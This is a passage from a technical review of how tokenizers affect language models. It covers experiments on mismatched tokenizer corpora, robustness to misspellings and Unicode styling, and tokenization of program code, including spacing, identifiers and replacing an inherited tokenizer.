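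The effect in BERT was probably smaller than in the 31-language experiment because the mismatch affected less of the text. Two collections of English share an alphabet and nearly all their common words, so their tokenizers split most sentences the same way and disagree mainly on slang and technical terms. A tokenizer trained without Chinese, however, handles every Chinese sentence badly. Pre-tokenization rules also affect every sentence, because they determine whether a space or an apostrophe can be part of a token. The effect in BERT could still be large on text full of words that the tokenizers split differently, which the tasks did not test separately.

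### Random variation in small experiments

Wegmann and colleagues checked their comparisons with a test of whether two models get different items right. This shows whether two particular models differ, but not whether the difference would remain after retraining with another random seed. A French experiment shows how much the seed can matter.

In *Right Tool, Right Job*, Wasserman and Beauchemin (2026) describe a 125-million-parameter model trained on 92 million words of French for BabyLM, a challenge that limits training data to 100 million words. When they rebuilt the training corpus and replaced the tokenizer, the score on a set of translated reasoning tasks fell from 51.0% to 43.3%. To find the cause, they trained a plain rebuild of the original model and three variants of that rebuild, each with a single change.

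| Model | Reasoning tasks | French grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.0% | 83.5% |
| New corpus and new tokenizer | 43.3% | 82.7% |
| Rebuild of the original | 46.1% | 83.1% |
| Rebuild with added instructions | 50.7% | 83.3% |
| Rebuild with different Wikipedia text | 50.7% | 83.1% |
| Rebuild with the new tokenizer | 43.5% | 82.7% |

Wasserman and Beauchemin's conclusion that the tokenizer caused the whole fall is firmer than the table supports. They base it on the fact that only the last model, which has the new tokenizer, scored as low as 43%. The fair comparison for that model is the plain rebuild, which scored 2.6 points higher. The original and the rebuild differ by 4.9 points, although only the order of the sentences in the corpus changed, so shuffling the text had a larger effect than changing the tokenizer.

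The swap also changed both the tokenizer's vocabulary size, from 50,000 entries to 16,000, and its training data, from the full training corpus to 25 million words of speech to children and other simple French. Even if the drop were real, the smaller vocabulary alone could explain it.

The scoring method adds more noise. In these tasks, the model's answer is the single answer word to which it gives the highest probability. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the model with the new corpus and tokenizer chose "non" 97.6% of the time, although the correct answer was usually "oui". A small shift in the probability of one word can therefore change the result for hundreds of questions. Wasserman and Beauchemin warn that differences of under about five points on these tasks mean little for models trained once. On the grammar test, which compares whole sentences, the tokenizer swap lowered the score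 by only 0.4 points.

The 31-language experiment is much more sensitive than the French one. Training the tokenizer only on English text changed average BPB by about 33 times the typical variation between random seeds. In the French experiment, the effect of the tokenizer corpus was about half the difference between two runs of the same recipe.

### Comparing strings inside one model

Another way to avoid these problems is to compare strings within a single model, so that they share the same training run, random seed and corpus. Lesci and colleagues did this with the regression discontinuity design from the first section, which compares strings that just made it into the vocabulary with strings that just missed it.

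They first ran BPE to build a list of 320,000 entries, then cut it at 8,000, 32,000 or 128,000 to make the tokenizers. They had to train new models because developers of open models seldom publish the strings that missed the cutoff. They trained the main model, which had 57 million parameters, and its tokenizer on the same 6 GB collection of English text.

For 5,000 strings around the cutoff, they measured the average log-probability that the model gave to each string where it occurred in held-out text. They left out strings that are part of a longer token in the vocabulary, since those would blur the comparison. Then they fitted the equation

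log-probability = *a* + *b* × rank + *ψ* × *W*

Here the rank is the string's position in the BPE list, and *W* is 1 if the string has its own token and 0 if it does not. The term *b* × rank accounts for later strings tending to be rarer. *ψ* is the jump at the cutoff, which is the effect of having a token.

At the cutoff of 32,000, the log-probability was −7.72 (about 1 in 2,250) for strings with their own token and −10.60 (about 1 in 40,000) for strings without. The difference of 2.88 corresponds to the roughly 17-fold effect. The probabilities of strings with their own token also varied less between contexts.

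The estimate did not depend much on the details. It was unstable when Lesci and colleagues used fewer than 500 strings, but settled once they had at least 1,000 on each side. Replacing the straight line with a flexible curve gave similar results. With WordPiece, another way to choose merges, the effect was 2.51 instead of 2.88.

Some preference for single tokens exists before training. An untrained model with 32,000 tokens gives each a probability of about 1 in 32,000, so it gives a string of two tokens a probability of about 1 in 32,000². The difference in log-probability is the natural logarithm of 32,000, or about 10.4. Most of this gap disappears within the first 2,000 of 50,000 training steps, and then it slowly grows again. Lesci and colleagues did not find out why.

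The 17-fold change is compatible with the much smaller changes in BPB in the other experiments because strings near position 32,000 are rare. If they made up one token in a thousand, an extra loss of 2.88 on each would raise the average loss by only about 0.003 per token. The average rises noticeably when a tokenizer splits a large part of the text, as it does with a language missing from its corpus.

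However, the result does not carry over directly to such a language, because the tokenizer and model in this experiment were trained on the same text. Every string left out of the vocabulary was therefore fairly rare in training. When the corpora are mismatched, common strings can be left out too, and the model then trains on their pieces much more often. Lesci and colleagues suggest that this extra training may be why the effect was weaker at the cutoff of 8,000, where the strings are more frequent. A mismatch might therefore have a smaller effect on each split string than the 17-fold effect found here, but affect far more of the text.

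## Unfamiliar spelling and formatting in ordinary text

People mistype words, leave out accents and paste in odd characters. Changing one letter can make a tokenizer split a common word into pieces, because its vocabulary holds only strings that were frequent in the tokenizer corpus. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example that a tokenizer trained on unedited web pages is more likely to have a single token for "teh" than one trained on carefully edited text.

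Mismatch with the tokenizer corpus does not appear to be the main problem. If it were, tokenizers trained on broader data should cope better with such text, and a model that reads single bytes should hardly suffer, since it has no learned vocabulary. Experiments give little support to either prediction.

### Questions that contain split words

One approach is to leave questions as they are and check whether models fail more often on those with split words. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) did this with four penalty functions that each score how badly a tokenizer has split a word.

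| Penalty | Calculation for a split word |
|---|---|
| Anomaly | Average of how unusual each token's embedding is within the vocabulary, from 0 to 1 |
| Under-training | Average of 1 − Land and Bartolo's cosine distance from unused tokens |
| Pairwise distance | Average cosine distance between neighbouring tokens of the word |
| Contextual | Weight × average of (1 − the probability the model gives each token after the preceding text) |

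A word with its own token has a penalty of 0. The weight in the last row is 2 for verbs, common nouns, adjectives and adverbs, and 1 for other words. A common noun split into three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.95 therefore has a contextual penalty of 2 × (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.05) ÷ 3 = 0.7.

Pawar and colleagues tested four open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters (Phi-3.5-mini, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B) on seven tasks, including geography questions, school mathematics and Python programming. For each of the 28 task-model pairs, they used a one-sided t-test to check whether the average penalty was higher for questions the model got wrong than for those it got right.

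The contextual penalty worked best. Scoring each question by its worst word gave a difference significant at the 5% level in 17 of the 28 combinations, where chance alone would produce one or two. The Mann–Whitney test, which does not assume a normal distribution, gave 16. But counting the tokens in a question and counting its split words each gave a significant difference in 12 combinations. For Llama 3, the relationship was reversed on two tasks, where the questions it answered correctly had more split words.

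Pawar and colleagues describe no control for how rare the words are, so rarity may explain some of the errors associated with bad tokenization. This is a particular problem for the contextual penalty, which is highest for words to which the model assigns low probability. In one of their examples, all four models failed to place Raysko Praskalo, a waterfall in Bulgaria, but correctly placed Helsinki in Finland. Every tokenizer split the waterfall's name, but those of Phi and Mistral also split "Helsinki", into three and four tokens respectively. Both models still answered correctly, presumably because Helsinki is much better known. Pawar and colleagues call bad tokenization a weak cause of errors and say that they have established only a correlation.

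### The same questions with altered spelling

Altering the spelling of a question avoids this problem, because the subject stays equally familiar. Altıntaş and colleagues built *TokSuite* on this idea. They trained 14 models that differ only in their tokenizer, each with about one billion parameters, not counting embeddings. The tokenizers come from existing models and have between 259 and about 256,000 entries. Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens, 40 billion of them English and 15 billion each Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. All 14 started from the same random numbers, so a token that occurs in several vocabularies had the same initial embedding in each.

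The core of the benchmark is 40 easy multiple-choice questions in all five languages, such as "The number of days in a week is". Smaller sets cover arithmetic and science. Native speakers altered the questions by hand in ways that real users might, which produced 4,941 items in total. A model's answer is the option with the highest log-probability per byte. The results are given as

relative accuracy drop = (accuracy on original questions − accuracy on altered questions) ÷ accuracy on original questions

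A model that falls from 80% to 60% has a drop of 0.25.

This measure favours weak models because their accuracy starts closer to chance. With four options, guessing gives about 25%, so a model that falls from 50% to chance loses only half its accuracy, a drop of 0.5. Altıntaş and colleagues also selected questions that more than 70% of the models answered correctly. Some of those answers were probably lucky, and almost any change to the text could make them wrong. Rewording an English question without introducing errors caused an average drop of 0.08, a useful baseline for the other results.

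### A misplaced space in Turkish

The Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" means "number of days". If a typist presses the space bar one letter late, it becomes "güns ayısı". The table shows how five tokenizers split the two versions, and how much performance their models lost on Turkish typing errors in general.

| Tokenizer | gün sayısı | güns ayısı | Drop on Turkish typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | gün + sayısı | gü + ns + ay + ısı | 0.22 |
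| mBERT | gün + sayısı | gün + s + ay + ısı | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | g + ün + say + ısı | gün + s + ay + ısı | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | seven tokens, including n + say | the same, but with ns + ay instead of n + say | 0.22 |
| ByT5 | 13 bytes | the same 13 bytes, two of them swapped | 0.11 |

With Llama 3.2's tokenizer, two meaningful tokens become four new ones. One of them, "ay", is the Turkish word for "moon" or "month", which doesn't help answer a question about days. ByT5 reads bytes, so its input hardly changes.

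Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that tokenizers with whole-word tokens tend to be more vulnerable to noise than those with smaller pieces. GPT-2 doesn't fit this pattern well. Its tokenizer splits the correct phrase into seven tokens, and the error leaves five of them unchanged, yet the model lost as much on Turkish typing errors as Llama 3.2 did. The numbers are also rough because the benchmark has only about 30 Turkish items for each type of change, so the difference between 0.11 and 0.22 is two or three answers.

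A spelling mistake can improve the segmentation. The correct Turkish word "saatteki" ("in the hour") contains "saat" ("hour"), but Gemma 2's tokenizer splits it into "sa", "atte" and "ki". It splits the misspelling "saatdeki" into "saat", "de" and "ki", which are the actual parts of the word. On Turkish grammatical errors, though, the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer had the largest drop of the 14 models, 0.29.

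### Noise, accents and styled letters

The next table shows results for seven of the tokenizers and the average for all 14. Noise includes typing errors, missing letters and scanning errors.

| Tokenizer | Learned from | Accuracy on originals | Noise, English | Noise, other languages | Optional accents | Unicode styling | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | English | 76% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
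| XGLM | many languages | 86% | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| ByT5 | nothing (bytes) | 80% | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| GPT-2 | English | 84% | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 | many languages | 87% | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Aya | many languages | 84% | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Tekken | many languages | 85% | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
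| All 14 | | 84% | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

Noise caused an average drop of 0.15 in English and 0.21 in the other languages. Altıntaş and colleagues attribute the gap to fragmentation, which they think does more harm in languages with complicated word forms. However, one non-English test uses Chinese written in Latin letters without spaces, and the drop there was 0.53. With spaces, the drop was 0.60, so the missing spaces are evidently not the main problem. The test without spaces widens the gap between English and the other languages, but it is weak evidence about the effect of noise.

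The figure of 0.44 for optional accents also combines different changes in Farsi and Chinese. Farsi writers normally leave out short vowels but can mark them with small signs above and below the letters. Adding these signs caused an average drop of 0.41. The Chinese items are in Pinyin, the standard Latin spelling of Chinese, with accents to mark the tones. Their drop was 0.49, smaller than the 0.60 for Pinyin without accents, so the change of script probably causes the drop and the accents may even help. Using the wrong accent in Italian, such as é for è, caused a drop of only 0.10.

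Some changes are invisible to a reader. Replacing Latin letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "а", caused an average drop of 0.11 in English. Zero-width characters had almost no effect in Chinese but caused a drop of 0.24 in Farsi, which uses them to control how letters join. The model with mBERT's tokenizer, which removes or replaces these characters, lost only 0.09.

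The largest drop came from Unicode styling. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has separate characters for many decorative versions of Latin letters. The word "python" takes six bytes in ordinary letters but 24 in the "double-struck" letters 𝕡𝕪𝕥𝕙𝕠𝕟. The average relative drop of 0.53 would take a model from 95% to about 45%.

XGLM's tokenizer avoids most of this through Unicode normalization, which converts different encodings of a text into one standard form before the tokenizer splits it. The mildest forms of normalization only unify equivalent encodings of the same character. For example, "é" can be a single character or an "e" followed by a separate accent, and a tokenizer without normalization may have different tokens for the two. XGLM uses a stronger form, NFKC, which also turns decorative letters into ordinary ones. On the styles that NFKC undoes, XGLM lost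 0.09, while the other 13 models lost between 0.58 and 0.67.

XGLM had the worst average of all 14, at 0.53, on changes that NFKC does not alter, such as upside-down letters or hyphens between letters. Its advantage therefore comes from a fixed conversion rule, not from its tokenizer's training data. The conversion also loses information. It turns a superscript 2 into an ordinary 2, so the model can no longer write the superscript.

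Ordinary technical formatting causes similar trouble. All 14 models recognised "m^3" as a unit of volume. Only eight recognised it when dollar signs surrounded it, as in the typesetting language LaTeX, and only two did when the 3 was also in braces.

### What the tokenizer corpus can explain

TokenMonster, the most robust tokenizer on average, learned its 32,000 tokens from English alone. The model using it had an average drop of 0.17 and did better than average on noise in the other four languages. GPT-2's tokenizer, also trained only on English, had an average drop of 0.25, in the middle of the range for multilingual tokenizers (0.22 to 0.27). If languages missing from the tokenizer's training data were the main cause of these failures, these two tokenizers should have had the largest drops.

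TokenMonster's model lost the smallest share of its accuracy on the altered questions, but it also had the lowest accuracy on the original ones. Multiplying each model's average original accuracy by the share it kept gives a rough estimate of its accuracy on the altered questions. The estimate is 63% for TokenMonster's model and between 62% and 67% across all 14 models, which suggests that its smaller loss did not make it more accurate than the others.

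Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that TokenMonster benefits from consistency. Many tokenizers have separate tokens for "hello", " hello" and "Hello", whereas TokenMonster treats such variants alike. It also separates accents from their letters during normalization, so a Turkish "ş" typed as "s" keeps its base letter. Both are design choices that do not depend on the tokenizer corpus. TokenMonster also has no fixed pre-tokenization rules and chooses tokens with its own method instead of BPE.

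Off-the-shelf tokenizers differ in all of these respects at once, as well as in vocabulary size and how they handle digits. Altıntaş and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute a difference in results to any one factor. Their experiment shows how much the choice of a complete tokenizer matters, but unlike the 31-language experiment, it can't isolate the effect of the text used to train the tokenizer.

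ByT5 provides the clearest evidence that learned segmentation does not explain all of the loss. It has no merge rules that a spelling error could disrupt, yet it lost 0.22 on average, close to the average of 0.24 for all 14 models. It did much better than average on English spelling and grammar, losing 0.04 compared with 0.11. But it lost 0.42 on Farsi vowel signs and 0.53 on Unicode styling, about the same as the other models. Such text was probably rare in the model corpus, so a model would have had little chance to learn it with any tokenizer.

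ByT5's result does not show exactly how much of the drop learned segmentation causes, because its model was also trained on less than half as much text as any of the other models within the same token budget. Styled letters also make its input longer, as the "python" example shows.

An error can also mislead a model without fragmenting a word. Changing "week" to "weak" in the question about the number of days made 6 of the 14 models fail, although each word has its own token.

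### Model size and training

Altıntaş and colleagues tested whether larger models cope better by training models with 300 million, one billion and seven billion parameters, all with Llama 3.2's tokenizer. Accuracy on the original questions rose from 78% to 87% and then 93%, but the average drop changed little, at 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22. The drop for noise in English fell from 0.20 to 0.15 and then 0.09 as size increased, while the drop for Unicode styling stayed close to 0.6.

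Their other results cast doubt on their conclusion that the tokenizer's design matters more for robustness than a model's size, data or length of training. When they retrained the one-billion-parameter model from different random starting values, its average drop ranged from 0.24 to 0.27. The average drops for all 14 tokenizers except TokenMonster lie between 0.22 and 0.27, which is not much wider than the range from retraining one model.

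The ranking also changed when they trained four of the models on the same text instead of the same number of tokens. In the main experiment, the drop was 0.22 with the tokenizer of the open model Comma and 0.26 with those of Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3. With the same text, all four drops were between 0.23 and 0.25, and Comma's tokenizer no longer had an advantage.

Released models with the same tokenizers had smaller drops. Google's Gemma 2 2B lost 0.17, and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B lost 0.11, which was 0.15 less than the one-billion-parameter model with the same tokenizer. That difference is larger than the gap of 0.10 between the best and worst of the 14 tokenizers. The released models also differ in size and data, so their smaller drops can't all be attributed to training length. On LaTeX, the average drop was 0.22 for the 14 models and 0.09 for the released ones, as one would expect if the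 smaller models had seen too little LaTeX.

### Typing errors in larger models

Typing errors still lower the scores of models far more capable than these. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered one letter in 10% of the words in a question, either replacing it with one from a neighbouring key or swapping it with the letter next to it. On school mathematics problems, Qwen3.5 9B fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with wrong keys and to 56.9% with swaps. Adding fillers such as "um" barely changed its score (84.0%). OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with wrong keys, averaged over four tasks. With reasoning mode on, it fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%.

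Zhu and colleagues attribute the wrong answers to fragmentation. Among questions that a model had answered correctly in their original form, the odds of a wrong answer nearly doubled with a one standard deviation increase in fragmentation. However, this analysis pools texts with errors in 5% to 30% of words. More errors produce more fragments but also leave less of the question readable, so fragmentation may not explain the whole increase.

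A control for length is inconclusive. Llama 3.1 8B answered 500 mathematics problems in several versions with almost equal numbers of tokens. It scored 66.2% with harmless padding, 64.2% with wrong keys and 68.2% with swaps. Both kinds of error fragmented the text equally, but only wrong keys lowered the score below that for padding, by ten problems. In the main experiment, swaps at the same error rate had lowered this model's score to 42.0%, which is hard to reconcile with the 68.2% in the control.

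Part of the loss in mathematics occurs because some swaps change the question itself. If a swap turns 48 into 84, no tokenizer could recover the original. When a swap affected a number, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong, compared with 33% when it did not.

The amount of fragmentation also poorly predicts how much accuracy falls. Llama 3.3 70B scored 95% on 100 clean mathematics problems and 79% with swaps in 10% of the words. It scored 93% with simulated scanning errors in 20% of the words, although these caused about three times as much fragmentation as the swaps. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the scanning errors produce pieces that appeared in the model's training data. Meta has not published that data, which could confirm this explanation.

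Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, avoided the problem with numbers by leaving them intact. They simulated typing errors on the keyboards of 12 languages and tested 18 open models. With errors in 10% of words, the smallest of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models lost 9.9% of its average score and the largest lost 3.7%. Qwen3 showed no such trend. Gemma lost nothing in English or Greek, 9% to 11% in Arabic, Hindi and Bengali, and 11.9% in Russian. Russian is well represented in most training data, so a shortage of training text probably doesn't fully explain the losses.

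These simulations do not apply to Chinese or Japanese, where people usually type the sound of a word and choose the characters from a list. A wrong choice produces a valid character, which may well have its own token, so the error can change the meaning without splitting the text into more tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) points out that most research on typing errors has focused on English.

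Zhao and colleagues also compared their realistic errors with random ones. With errors in 40% of words, Gemma 3 4B scored 42.7% on mathematics with realistic errors and 26.0% with random ones. The gap was much smaller on reading comprehension (64.9% against 63.2%). The mathematics result would overstate the difference if the random errors also changed numbers. They attribute the difference to common typing errors already appearing in models' training text. If so, a model can learn to interpret a misspelled word from its training text, even when the tokenizer has no token for that word.

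## Program code

A missing or extra space in a question rarely changes its meaning, but in a program it can change what the program does. Code also contains many things that rarely appear in prose, such as long runs of spaces, strings of brackets and names made of several words joined together. A tokenizer trained mostly on prose has few suitable tokens for them.

### Spaces, brackets and names

Google's T5, released in 2019, could not represent curly brackets, which mark the start and end of blocks of code in C, Java and JavaScript. Its developers had deleted every web page with a curly bracket from their training data, as a quick way to remove stray code. T5's tokenizer had no byte tokens to fall back on, so it replaced each curly bracket with a general token for unknown characters.

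OpenAI's GPT-2 tokenizer works with bytes, so it can represent any program, but it has no token for a run of spaces. If a line of Python starts with eight spaces, the first seven become separate tokens and the eighth joins the word after it. CodeGen, a later code model from Salesforce, kept GPT-2's vocabulary and added tokens for runs of spaces and tabs. Dagan, Synnaeve and Rozière found in *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation* (2024) that CodeGen's tokenizer needs 20% fewer tokens than GPT-2's for program code and the same number for English.

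Some tokenizers discard indentation altogether, which is worse than using too many tokens for it. In Python, indentation determines which lines belong to a loop:

```
for x in items:
    check(x)
    report()
```

In Python, the spaces before "report()" can determine whether a program calls it after every item in a loop or only once, at the end. A tokenizer that drops leading spaces turns both versions into the same tokens, so no model using it could tell them apart. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which presents a Turkish language model, tested whether four Turkish tokenizers could encode and decode 540 code files without changing them. BERTurk's tokenizer reproduced none of the files exactly, and TabiBERT's reproduced 49%. The new model's tokenizer, which keeps indentation and has 11 tokens for runs of 3 to 16 spaces, reproduced all of them.

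Punctuation causes the opposite problem, tokens that are too long. A compiler treats "());" as four symbols, but BPE joins symbols that often occur together. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) examined 200 snippets in each of six programming languages. At least half of the punctuation marks ended in the middle of a longer token with every tokenizer except Gemma's, for which 17% did. Long punctuation tokens reduce the number of tokens, but their boundaries do not match the units of the programming language. One of the measures in *TokEval* scores how well token boundaries match these units.

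Names are the third difficulty. Programmers cannot put spaces in a name, so they write "sortedList" (camelCase, usual in Java) or "sorted_list" (snake_case, usual in Python). BPE may split such names into sensible parts. *On the Effect of Token Merging on Pre-trained Models for Code* (2025) notes that "getUserDetails" may become "get", "User" and "Details". Other splits are less helpful. *TOKDRIFT* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) reports that Llama 3's tokenizer splits "sortedLst" into "sorted", "L" and "st", but "sorted_lst" into "sorted" and "_lst".

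Capital letters make the splits worse, and many programmers write the names of constants entirely in capitals. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, "triangle_area" takes two tokens, while "TRIANGLE_AREA" takes three, "TRI", "ANGLE" and "_AREA". *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) shows the same effect in English words, with Llama 3's tokenizer using three tokens for "unbelievably" and six for "UNBELIEVABLY". Words in capitals are rare in prose, so BPE learns few long tokens for them.

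### Normalized sequence length

Dagan and colleagues measured how compactly different tokenizers encode code with a ratio called normalized sequence length (NSL):

NSL = tokens from the tokenizer for a set of files ÷ tokens from Llama's tokenizer for the same files

Normalized sequence length (NSL) compares how many tokens two tokenizers produce for the same text. An NSL of 0.75 means that a tokenizer produces 25% fewer tokens than Llama's. The parity ratio used for human languages instead compares two languages under one tokenizer. For code, Dagan and colleagues took 1,000 files in each of 30 programming languages and averaged the 30 results, so languages with long files count no more than the others.

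| Tokenizer | Vocabulary size | NSL, code | NSL, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,000 | 1.19 | 0.86 |
| Llama | 32,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CodeGen | 50,000 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| StarCoder | 49,000 | 0.87 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4 | 100,000 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| InCoder | 50,000 | 0.74 | 1.02 |

GPT-2 and InCoder have vocabularies of the same size, but InCoder's tokenizer was trained on source code. It uses 38% fewer tokens than GPT-2's for code and 19% more for English. InCoder's pre-tokenization rules are also less restrictive, so the tokenizer's training data does not explain the whole difference.

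To isolate the effect of the corpus, Dagan and colleagues trained tokenizers on 10 billion characters each and varied only the shares of code, English and other languages. As expected, tokenizers trained on more code encoded code in fewer tokens. But the normalized sequence length (NSL) for any one kind of text varied by only 5 to 6 percentage points. For example, raising the share of other languages from 10% to 50% improved their NSL by only about 5%. An even mix of the three gave the best average NSL.

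Pre-tokenization changed the NSL for code about three times as much as the mix of training text did. Dagan and colleagues compared two sets of rules with no rules, using tokenizers with 32,000 entries, all trained on 70% code and 30% English. Their own rules, called Punct, always separate a period from the word after it, so ".append" takes at least two tokens. The NSL was 0.86 with Punct, 0.81 with GPT-4's rules, which allow ".append" as one token, and 0.69 with no rules, a range of 17 points. With no rules and a larger vocabulary, a tokenizer had a single token for the common line "import numpy as np". Enlarging the vocabulary from 32,000 to 100,000 entries under GPT-4's rules lowered the NSL by 7 points, to 0.74.

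### Names from a single project

More code in the tokenizer corpus does not help if too much of it comes from a few projects. Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026), in *From Where Words Come*, trained a BPE tokenizer on 36,052 files in 18 programming languages and counted how many projects contained each merged string. "PHPFHIR" occurred in only one, a PHP project that includes its name in many identifiers. Some such tokens were among the first 5,000 merges, where one would expect widely used strings.

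They also used Land and Bartolo's indicators to select the 2% of tokens in each of three code models that looked most under-trained. In StarCoder2, 44% of the selected tokens were complete or partial names of variables and functions, some of which may be glitch tokens. In Qwen2.5-Coder, only 0.1% were such names, and 93% were words or characters in non-Latin scripts. These percentages show which kinds of token are most suspect in each model, not how many tokens are under-trained. Qwen2.5-Coder's vocabulary is also three times as large as StarCoder2's and covers many more human languages.

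Chizhov and colleagues' remedy is to skip any merge that occurs in too few projects. A longer token cannot occur in more projects than its parts do, so skipping a merge also rules out every token BPE would have built from it. They tested Java tokenizers on projects newer than the tokenizer corpus. Requiring each merge to occur in at least 20 projects raised the number of tokens used on the new code from 19,585 to 20,741. Compression barely changed (from 3.90 to 3.92 bytes per token), so the names from single projects had been taking up vocabulary slots without shortening other code.

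### Replacing an inherited tokenizer

Developers often build a code model by training an existing language model further on code, usually keeping its tokenizer. Meta's Code Llama (2023), for example, uses the tokenizer of Llama 2, which came from the first Llama. Dagan and colleagues asked what would have happened if Meta had replaced the tokenizer.

They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on general text with Llama's tokenizer. They then switched to a new tokenizer and continued training for 500 billion tokens, mostly code. To give the new tokens reasonable starting embeddings, they derived them from the old tokens' embeddings. The table shows the share of problems in two sets of short Python tasks for which the model's code passed all the tests on a single attempt.

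| Tokenizer during further training | NSL, code | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's, unchanged | 1.00 | 20.5% | 28.0% |
| New, with Punct rules | 0.86 | 21.1% | 28.6% |
| New, with GPT-4's rules | 0.81 | 20.5% | 27.2% |
| New, with no rules | 0.69 | 18.0% | 24.5% |

With GPT-4's rules, the model needed 19% fewer tokens for code and solved about as many problems. Removing the rules saved the most tokens but clearly reduced accuracy. Models with the new tokenizers also trained on more text within the same 500 billion tokens, but this explains little of the result. When Dagan and colleagues trained on equal amounts of text, the models scored 20.7% on HumanEval with Punct rules and 19.7% with GPT-4's.

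Adapting a model to a new tokenizer takes a lot of training. After 5 billion tokens, the model with the Punct tokenizer was still far behind the one that had kept Llama's. After 50 billion, the gap had almost disappeared, so Dagan and colleagues recommend switching only for training runs of at least that length. When they trained only the embeddings and the output layer for all 500 billion tokens, one model scored 17.8% on HumanEval, compared with 22.2% when they trained the whole network.

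Llama 2 7B was also switched to three new tokenizers of 80,000 entries each. The resulting models scored between 30.4% and 31.2% on HumanEval, slightly below Code Llama's 32.1%, and between 41.4% and 42.6% on MBPP, where Code Llama scored 41.9%. Vocabulary size made no clear difference either, as the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored between 20.5% and 20.8% on HumanEval with vocabularies from 32,000 to 256,000 entries.

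The tokenizer without rules can also produce tokens that run across line breaks, so a prompt that ends at a line break may end partway through a token that the model has learned as a unit. One model with this tokenizer solved 0.1% of the HumanEval problems when it continued from the end of the prompt. It solved 18.8% with token healing, which removes the last tokens of the prompt and has the model generate replacements that fit the removed text. Token healing made almost no difference with the other tokenizers.

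This tokenizer also had the most even token usage, as measured by Rényi entropy. Across the few models that Dagan and colleagues compared, higher entropy went with lower HumanEval scores (a correlation of −0.78), but a single bad tokenizer can have a large effect on a correlation over so few models. In *TokEval*, by contrast, more even usage went with better predictions.

The comparison most relevant to mismatch is between Llama's tokenizer, which Meta did not design for code, and the new tokenizers, which were trained mostly on code. Llama's tokenizer split programs into more tokens, which made them slower and more expensive to process, but after enough training the model wrote code about as well as with the new ones. In their experiment on corpus shares, Dagan and colleagues did not train models with the tokenizers, so they measured only how the shares affected the number of tokens.

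### Rewriting a program without changing what it does

Many individual answers could change even when average scores are equal. Li and colleagues built TokDrift to look for such changes. It compares a model's answers before and after a small edit that changes a program's tokens but not what the program does.

One of their examples is a call to a function named "factorial", which programmers write after a period. Many pre-tokenization rules let a punctuation mark or a space join the letters after it:

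1. In ".factorial", the period and the letters form a single chunk. The tokenizer's merge rules turn this into ".factor" and "ial".
2. In ". factorial", the space joins the letters instead, so the period is a chunk of its own. The tokens are "." and " factorial", presumably because the whole word with a space before it is common in ordinary text.

Adding a space that Python ignores changed how a model translated a Python program into another programming language. With the original spacing, the model defined a function named "comb" but later called it as "combin", so the translation failed. With the added space, the translation was correct.

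TokDrift has 24 such rewrites. Six change the style of names, for example from camelCase to snake_case, and 18 add spaces next to punctuation. Li and colleagues applied them one at a time to 1,546 Python and Java programs from eight benchmarks. In two benchmarks the model must fix a bug, in four it must translate between Python and Java, and in the other two it must describe a program in words and then write a working program from its own description. Automatic tests check whether each answer is correct. The nine models are small, medium and large versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters. They always choose the most probable next token, so none of the changes in their output come from random sampling.

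The main measure is

sensitivity = samples whose answer changes between correct and incorrect ÷ samples that the rewrite alters

Suppose a benchmark has 200 programs and a rewrite alters 100 of them. If five answers become wrong and four become right, accuracy falls by half a percentage point, but the sensitivity is 9% because nine of the 100 results changed.

Most changes in accuracy were small. Averaged over the nine models, they ranged from −2.90 points, for adding a space after every operator in Java, to +0.32, for capitalising the first letter of Java names. The largest single drop was in Llama 3 8B, whose accuracy on Java fell from 43.15% to 34.88% when spaces were added after operators. The same rewrite lowered the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama by 0.39 points and that of the largest Qwen model by 0.13.

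Sensitivity averaged 9.26% for changes to names and 8.29% for changes to spacing, much higher than these figures suggest. Larger models were less sensitive to spacing, but the differences between sizes were not statistically significant for names.

| Models | Rewrites | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Names | 11.48% | 10.68% | 9.43% |
| Llama 3 | Spacing | 10.22% | 10.99% | 8.51% |
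| Qwen2.5-Coder | Names | 7.73% | 7.95% | 8.27% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Spacing | 7.07% | 8.87% | 5.71% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | Names | 9.88% | 8.95% | 8.95% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | Spacing | 8.36% | 8.71% | 6.26% |

The output of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, the most accurate of the nine models, switched between correct and incorrect in 6.09% of all cases. Li and colleagues also report a maximum of 60% under a single rewrite, but some rewrites alter few programs in a given benchmark, so this figure may be based on only a few answers.

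### Names that split differently

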